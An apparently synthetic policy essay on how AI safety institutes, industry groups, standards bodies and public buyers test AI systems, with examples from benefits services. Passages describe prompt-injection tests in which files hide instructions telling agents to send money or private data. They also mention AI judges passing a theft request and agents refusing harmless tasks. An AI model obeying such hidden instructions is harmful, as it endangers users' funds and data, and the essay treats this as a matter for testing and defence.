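The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes shows why several laboratories should try a protocol before anyone relies on it. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

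On school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. All three had given it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their staff then shared code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each test program picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. If a contract had set a pass mark of 92%, the model would have passed in Britain and the United States but failed in Singapore because of a fault in the testing.

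The second disagreement came instead from the instructions the institutes gave the model. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the Americans got a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. (The score combines precision and recall, as in MÖVE's measure of factual correctness.) The Americans had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others used basic instructions. No one had made a mistake, so the institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different instructions.

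A range is useful to researchers, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a product has passed. A standard for public services would have to specify one set of instructions, and the obvious choice is the set that the service uses with the public. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction. Testers should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should give every model the same instructions depends on what they want to find out.

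### Agents in nine languages

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the third exercise, the network moved from testing conversations to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the list.

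In the part led by Singapore, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send money or private data to a stranger. Still others were harmless but unclear, such as emailing information to someone who shares a name with another contact.

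The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the unclear tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. Each model tried each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so most differences between languages are hard to interpret. Translation added further noise, because a translator might change a person's name in the task but not in the software the agent had to search, and the agent would then fail because of the mismatch.

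The main disagreements were about marking. Depending on the language, one AI judge differed from the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as harmless. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human markers failed it for going partway, but some judges passed it. The human markers also could not always agree with one another on whether a task was malicious, or whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

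After the second exercise, the organisers used two AI judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions into each language, and kept the judges' marks off the main sheet that people filled in, so that the marks would not influence them. During the third exercise, they also rewrote the judges' instructions, which had listed only ways to fail, to define a pass. For future rounds, Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on borderline tasks before testing starts. In a benefits office, this might mean deciding whether an assistant may tell a claimant's adult daughter when a payment will arrive. Caseworkers and privacy lawyers are better placed to decide that than the engineers who run the test.

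Singapore ran the main tests and the others marked the results, so this part compared differences in marking more than differences between laboratories. In a separate part on cybersecurity, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia all ran tests on two further models. They agreed on a baseline and then varied one setting at a time, which is a good way to learn which settings a protocol must specify. Changing the agents' instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Making the output more random reduced one model's success but not the other's.

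Repetition mattered more. One model made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A laboratory that tried each of those tasks once could have reported either result. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts, so five may be a sensible number for a protocol. Doubling the amount of text the models could process barely helped them, although AISI has found large gains from raising that limit in another hacking test. Laboratories therefore need to repeat such comparisons as models change.

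### What the institutes could agree on

The network finished its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting held in Seoul at that time. Several of the rules would have prevented the earlier disagreements. Under the guidance, laboratories should keep full logs, number each version of a test, record which company's servers ran the model, and try out a test on a few items before running all of it.

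Testers who adjust their instructions until the score improves should not report the score from the questions they used for tuning. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests looking closely at two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. For a test of 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300, and a score of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 points. NAAIMES offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a testbed with costly expert questions could reasonably tune on fewer.

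The guidance covers much less than a city needs. It applies to existing model tests that software can score, and it leaves out red teaming, agents, writing new tests and interpreting results. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they had no settled method for doing so when they met in December 2025, according to the network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They also disagreed about how flexible a template for test reports should be.

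Individual members have since published their own answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department (ISED), Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous details. Both papers are useful, but neither is a joint position. National interests also affect what members will agree to, and CAISI said in February 2026 that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

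### The Appia Foundation

Companies have started their own effort to turn general principles into things an assessor can check. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write public specifications for assessing AI. Appia calls itself a "connecting layer" between international standards and practical assessments, and doesn't intend to replace those standards.

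The specifications will have two layers, one for requirements and guidance and the other for "assessment enablement". The launch announcement describes them only in general terms. For example, a module in the first layer might require a benefits assistant to ignore instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. The matching module in the second layer might specify the test letters, the number of attempts and the records an assessor should see. Without the second module, each assessor would have to invent a test.

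Each organisation would use only the modules that suit its role. If a model developer shows that it meets a module's requirements, its customers can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the test. Appia calls this *pass-through*. If 500 public services use the same model, 500 separate checks of how its developer protects personal data in training would cost far more than one check and add almost no information.

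### How far one piece of evidence can travel

Test evidence can be passed from one organisation to the next only while the thing tested stays the same. Suppose a developer gives its model 5,000 documents containing hidden instructions, and the model obeys the instructions in 10 of them, a rate of 0.2%. This evidence is then passed along the supply chain to a city.

| Organisation | What it changes | Does the 0.2% still hold? |
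|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nothing, since it tests one version in English with its own settings | Yes, for that version and those settings |
| Cloud host | May compress the model or limit how much text it can read | Only if a repeat of some of the tests gives a similar result |
| Supplier of the benefits assistant | Adds instructions, a search tool and the power to edit case records | No, though the figure can help the supplier choose a model |
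| City | Adds its own letters, Spanish-speaking claimants and staff permissions | No, the city needs a test of the finished service |

The cloud host is easy to overlook, but NAAIMES warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts, and that the difference can be hard to see in average scores. A small repeat test on the chosen host costs little and can show whether the developer's evidence still applies.

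The figure is no longer proof of security once the model is part of the supplier's product, because the developer's model could only write text, while the supplier's assistant can change a bank account. In Gray Swan's competition, attack success rates varied greatly with the scenario, so a rate measured in one setting can't predict the rate in another. The supplier has to run new tests on its own product, and the city has to run more once it has set the permissions.

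Other evidence can remain valid when it passes from the developer to the city. If an assessor confirms what data the developer used to train a version of the model, or how the developer guards the model against theft, nothing the city does will make that finding untrue. The developer can't supply evidence about local benefit rules, because it doesn't know them.

Valid evidence about each part of a service doesn't guarantee that the whole service will meet a standard. Suppose one certificate accurately shows that a model answers 98% of questions correctly when it has the right page, and another that a search tool finds the right page 90% of the time. If the model always answers wrongly without the right page, the service will be correct 0.98 × 0.90 of the time, or about 88%. A city that requires 95% could buy these two good components and still have a service that falls short of its requirement.

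Each piece of evidence should state the conditions of the test, including the model version, host, settings, language and use. When a condition changes, the evidence should stop being valid until someone repeats the test, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. If an assessment scheme let customers reuse a certificate without checking these conditions, it would save money by skipping the tests that matter most to the public.

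### Does industry control the test?

The companies that write Appia's specifications will decide where pass-through ends, and they have a stake in that decision. The 13 founding members listed by the Linux Foundation are three AI developers (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft), the chip designer Arm, the telecoms company Ericsson, the payments company Mastercard, four makers of industrial equipment or electronics (Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric), Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. The list includes no public body, university, consumer group or trade union. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that people affected by AI decisions about loans, schools and jobs deserve to know that the systems meet criteria that "hold up to scrutiny", but none of the founding members represents those people.

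Developers benefit if their own tests count for as much as possible and customers are responsible for the rest. Some members could also gain from a larger assessment market. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and the chief executive of Armilla AI said shared criteria would make AI systems more insurable. Such a group could write a technically sound test that still measures what is convenient for companies, such as whether documents exist, instead of whether claimants get the right answer.

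The members don't all want the same thing, however. Mastercard and Siemens put AI into products and services for their customers, so they have a reason to demand strong evidence from developers like OpenAI and Google. This should limit how far developers can weaken the rules on models. It protects a city's residents less, since they come after all these companies in the supply chain and have no contract with any of them.

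The case for letting companies lead rests on knowledge and speed. They know how their models behave on different servers and which records an assessor could realistically obtain. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that tests by CAISI and AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems, and that it wants standards to build on that kind of practice. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from the University of Oxford, finds that international standards often remain abstract and don't keep pace with the most advanced AI. It suggests combining the rigour of formal standards with the newer methods in developers' own safety frameworks, rather than leaving the matter to companies.

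Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them draft the format of the evidence. But how many eligible families a chatbot may turn away is a question of public policy, so public bodies should decide it after hearing from the people affected. Appia is open to new members, so a city association or a claimants' group could apply. Before relying on Appia's specifications, public bodies should find out whether such members would have a vote, what they would have to pay and whether Appia publishes objections.

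### The formal ISO/IEC committee

Formal international standards for AI come from JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its work includes ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that certifiers already use. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain, which comment and vote on successive drafts. Consensus means that no important group maintains a serious objection, even if some members would have preferred a different text.

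Companies take part here too. OpenAI says it participates in the committee, and national delegations generally include many industry experts. The difference is that a company has to work through a national body, which can also send officials, academics and consumer representatives. These people need time and money to attend, so a place in the delegation doesn't guarantee them much influence.

ISO and IEC have acknowledged that technical quality isn't enough. In December 2025, they and the UN's telecommunications agency issued the Seoul Statement. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) sets out their commitments to include social questions in their standards work and to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights. These commitments describe how the organisations will work, but they don't set a score that a system must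 reach to pass a test.

Appia and the committee could share the work, since an industry group can try out a specification quickly and a formal body can then examine it with a wider range of people. The Linux Foundation's SPDX format for listing software components followed this path and became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. In a formal review of a test for benefits chatbots, reviewers could ask why it includes only English. If public bodies adopted the industry version first, they would skip that review.

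### What makes a standard bind

A supplier has to follow either kind of specification only if a contract or a law requires it. Public bodies can usually change their contracts sooner than legislators can change the law.

Buyers sometimes give up the right to evaluate what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly bought an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school, which had AI governance experts on its staff, got the restrictions removed in last-minute negotiations. This suggests that they may have been standard wording that other customers accept without noticing.

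A US federal agency should not accept such terms. Two 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards and make sure their contracts allow both. But the memos apply only to agencies, not suppliers. If an agency breaks the requirements by forgetting to negotiate the right to test, its supplier can still refuse.

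A contract clause giving the government the right to evaluate suppliers' AI would close that gap. The General Services Administration (GSA) was drafting one in 2026, but a draft gives an agency no rights against a supplier until the wording is in a signed contract. A useful clause would also specify which test applies, what score the product needs, whether the agency may publish the results and what happens after a failure. It would cover the agency's logs and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. Cities and states could copy such wording, although federal purchasing rules don't apply to their own contracts.

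The clause should also name the version of the test. When Vals AI revised its benchmark on food assistance, one model's score fell by more than 16 points. After such a change, a supplier could fail with an unchanged product that had passed before. A contract that always refers to the latest version puts that risk on the supplier, while one that names a fixed version may leave the city enforcing rules that are years out of date. A compromise is to fix the version and give both sides six months to adopt each revision.

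Legislation can impose requirements on suppliers whose customers have little bargaining power. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

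The law still needs standards because the word "appropriate" leaves out the detail, which European standards bodies are meant to supply. A company that follows a standard recognised under the Act can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. For most uses in Annex III, the supplier may carry out the conformity assessment itself. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules, as MyCity explained business rules, would probably fall outside the high-risk duties. A European city with such a chatbot should therefore put its requirements in the contract, whatever happens in December 2027.

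### Continuing evaluation under public law

Ho and colleagues argue that the United States already has much of the law it needs. Besides the memos on AI, they cite three older sources of duties for federal agencies. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. The Evidence Act requires them to plan how they will learn which programmes work, and procurement law links purchases to testing and performance. Evaluation under these laws continues for as long as a programme runs, whereas a benchmark or an audit covers a short period.

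They also want agencies to measure what difference the AI makes, which accuracy tests leave out. A benchmark may show that a benefits assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, but applicants might have done just as well with the website. Finding out requires a comparison group. In an invented example, an agency randomly offers the assistant to 1,000 of 2,000 applicants, and 62% of those offered it submit a complete and correct form, compared with 57% of the others. The assistant has raised the rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. The agency can use this result, but not a benchmark score, to justify the assistant's cost.

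Ho and colleagues themselves document that the older laws have often failed to produce good evaluations. Some agencies responded to the 1993 Act by choosing goals they were sure to meet, and others treated reporting as paperwork. The Social Security Administration's performance plan sets a target of 215 days for processing initial disability claims and relies on automation to reduce the backlog. It tracks overpayments and underpayments in general but contains little about the accuracy of the automated tools used to speed up claims. An agency could therefore meet its target for speed with a tool that makes more mistakes.

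Legal duties therefore don't remove the need for an agreed test, but they can keep an agency testing after public attention fades. Ho and colleagues identify independence and money as the main obstacles, and both can depend on politics. The AI memos are a weaker basis than legislation because each new administration can withdraw them. The second Trump administration replaced its predecessor's memos but kept many of the testing requirements.

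The memos also can't protect the staff who would do the work. NIST's ARIA pilot combined model tests, red teaming and trials with ordinary users on seven applications, which is close to what a public service needs. NIST published the results in November 2025 and planned further rounds, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that the further rounds were going ahead after the government's AI testing centre was reorganised.

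### What the Manchester Compact would add

Britain wants an international agreement on some of these questions. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

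The third guardrail would add the most to existing practice. If G20 governments accepted it, independent checks of developers could become an international expectation, and cities would have better evidence about the models inside the services they buy. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. But the proposal concerns the developers of the most advanced AI, so it would help mainly at the first stage of the supply chain and would not test whether a chatbot gives correct advice about housing.

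Agreement is far from certain. In September 2026 the G20 backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The AI objectives the G20 (2026) adopted are voluntary and rely on support from companies and research institutions. President Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Britain hopes the compact will be signed at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

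G20 declarations are political commitments, so a signed compact would still need national laws or contracts behind it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that it hoped to help establish good practice that could later feed into formal standards, and that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Britain's plans show how public services can fall outside binding rules. In late November a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said that AI tools had probably enabled it. A cybersecurity bill would require providers of essential services such as health and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. For government services, the Prime Minister's Office promised only an amendment committing to a review of whether the new rules should cover them.

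### Who should be in the room

A standard for public services needs people who aren't represented by Appia's founders or the AI institutes. For the benefits chatbot, the work could be divided as follows.

| Participant | What they decide | What they should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Service users, including people with disabilities and speakers of minority languages | Which mistakes do the most harm, and whether an answer is clear enough to act on | The legally correct answer |
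| Front-line staff | Which enquiries are typical, and when the chatbot must hand over to a person | Whether their own office's service has passed |
| Benefits lawyers and quality-control auditors | The reference answers and the dates on which they change | How much accuracy the public can afford |
| Public bodies that buy the service | The pass mark, the budget and the consequences of failure | The marking of their own service |
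| Developers and suppliers | What evidence they can produce, and in what format | The pass mark, or how far their evidence can travel |
| Testing laboratories and statisticians | The number of questions and tries, and the margin of error | Which harms matter most |
| Accreditation bodies | Whether a laboratory is competent to run the test | The content of the test |

Users and experts notice different problems, so neither group can replace the other. In NIST's ARIA pilot, people who tried one application rated a risk at 5.00 out of 10, while the experts who reviewed the conversations rated it at 3.58. For another application, the experts saw more risk than the red teamers who tested it (3.52 against 2.24). Amsterdam's advisory board and the city's chatbot users also ranked their priorities differently.

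Companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, but caseworkers have claims to process and claimants may lose a day's wages by attending. The organisers should pay users for their time, fund temporary cover for front-line staff and hold some meetings outside working hours. They can also bring concrete examples to discuss. Most claimants can compare two answers about a missed appointment and say which one would have left them without money, though few will want to debate confidence intervals.

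Voting rules matter as much as attendance, because public participants can only advise if suppliers hold most of the votes. A workable rule would give no group more than a third of the votes and require a majority of users' representatives to approve any change to which harms count or how many errors the standard allows. Suppliers could still show that a requirement is technically impossible, and the committee would have to publish its reply.

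The group also needs to meet again after the standard takes effect. Caseworkers will see mistakes that the test missed, and suppliers will find test questions with wrong answers. A small standing panel could correct clear errors within days and leave changes to the pass mark for an annual vote by the full group.
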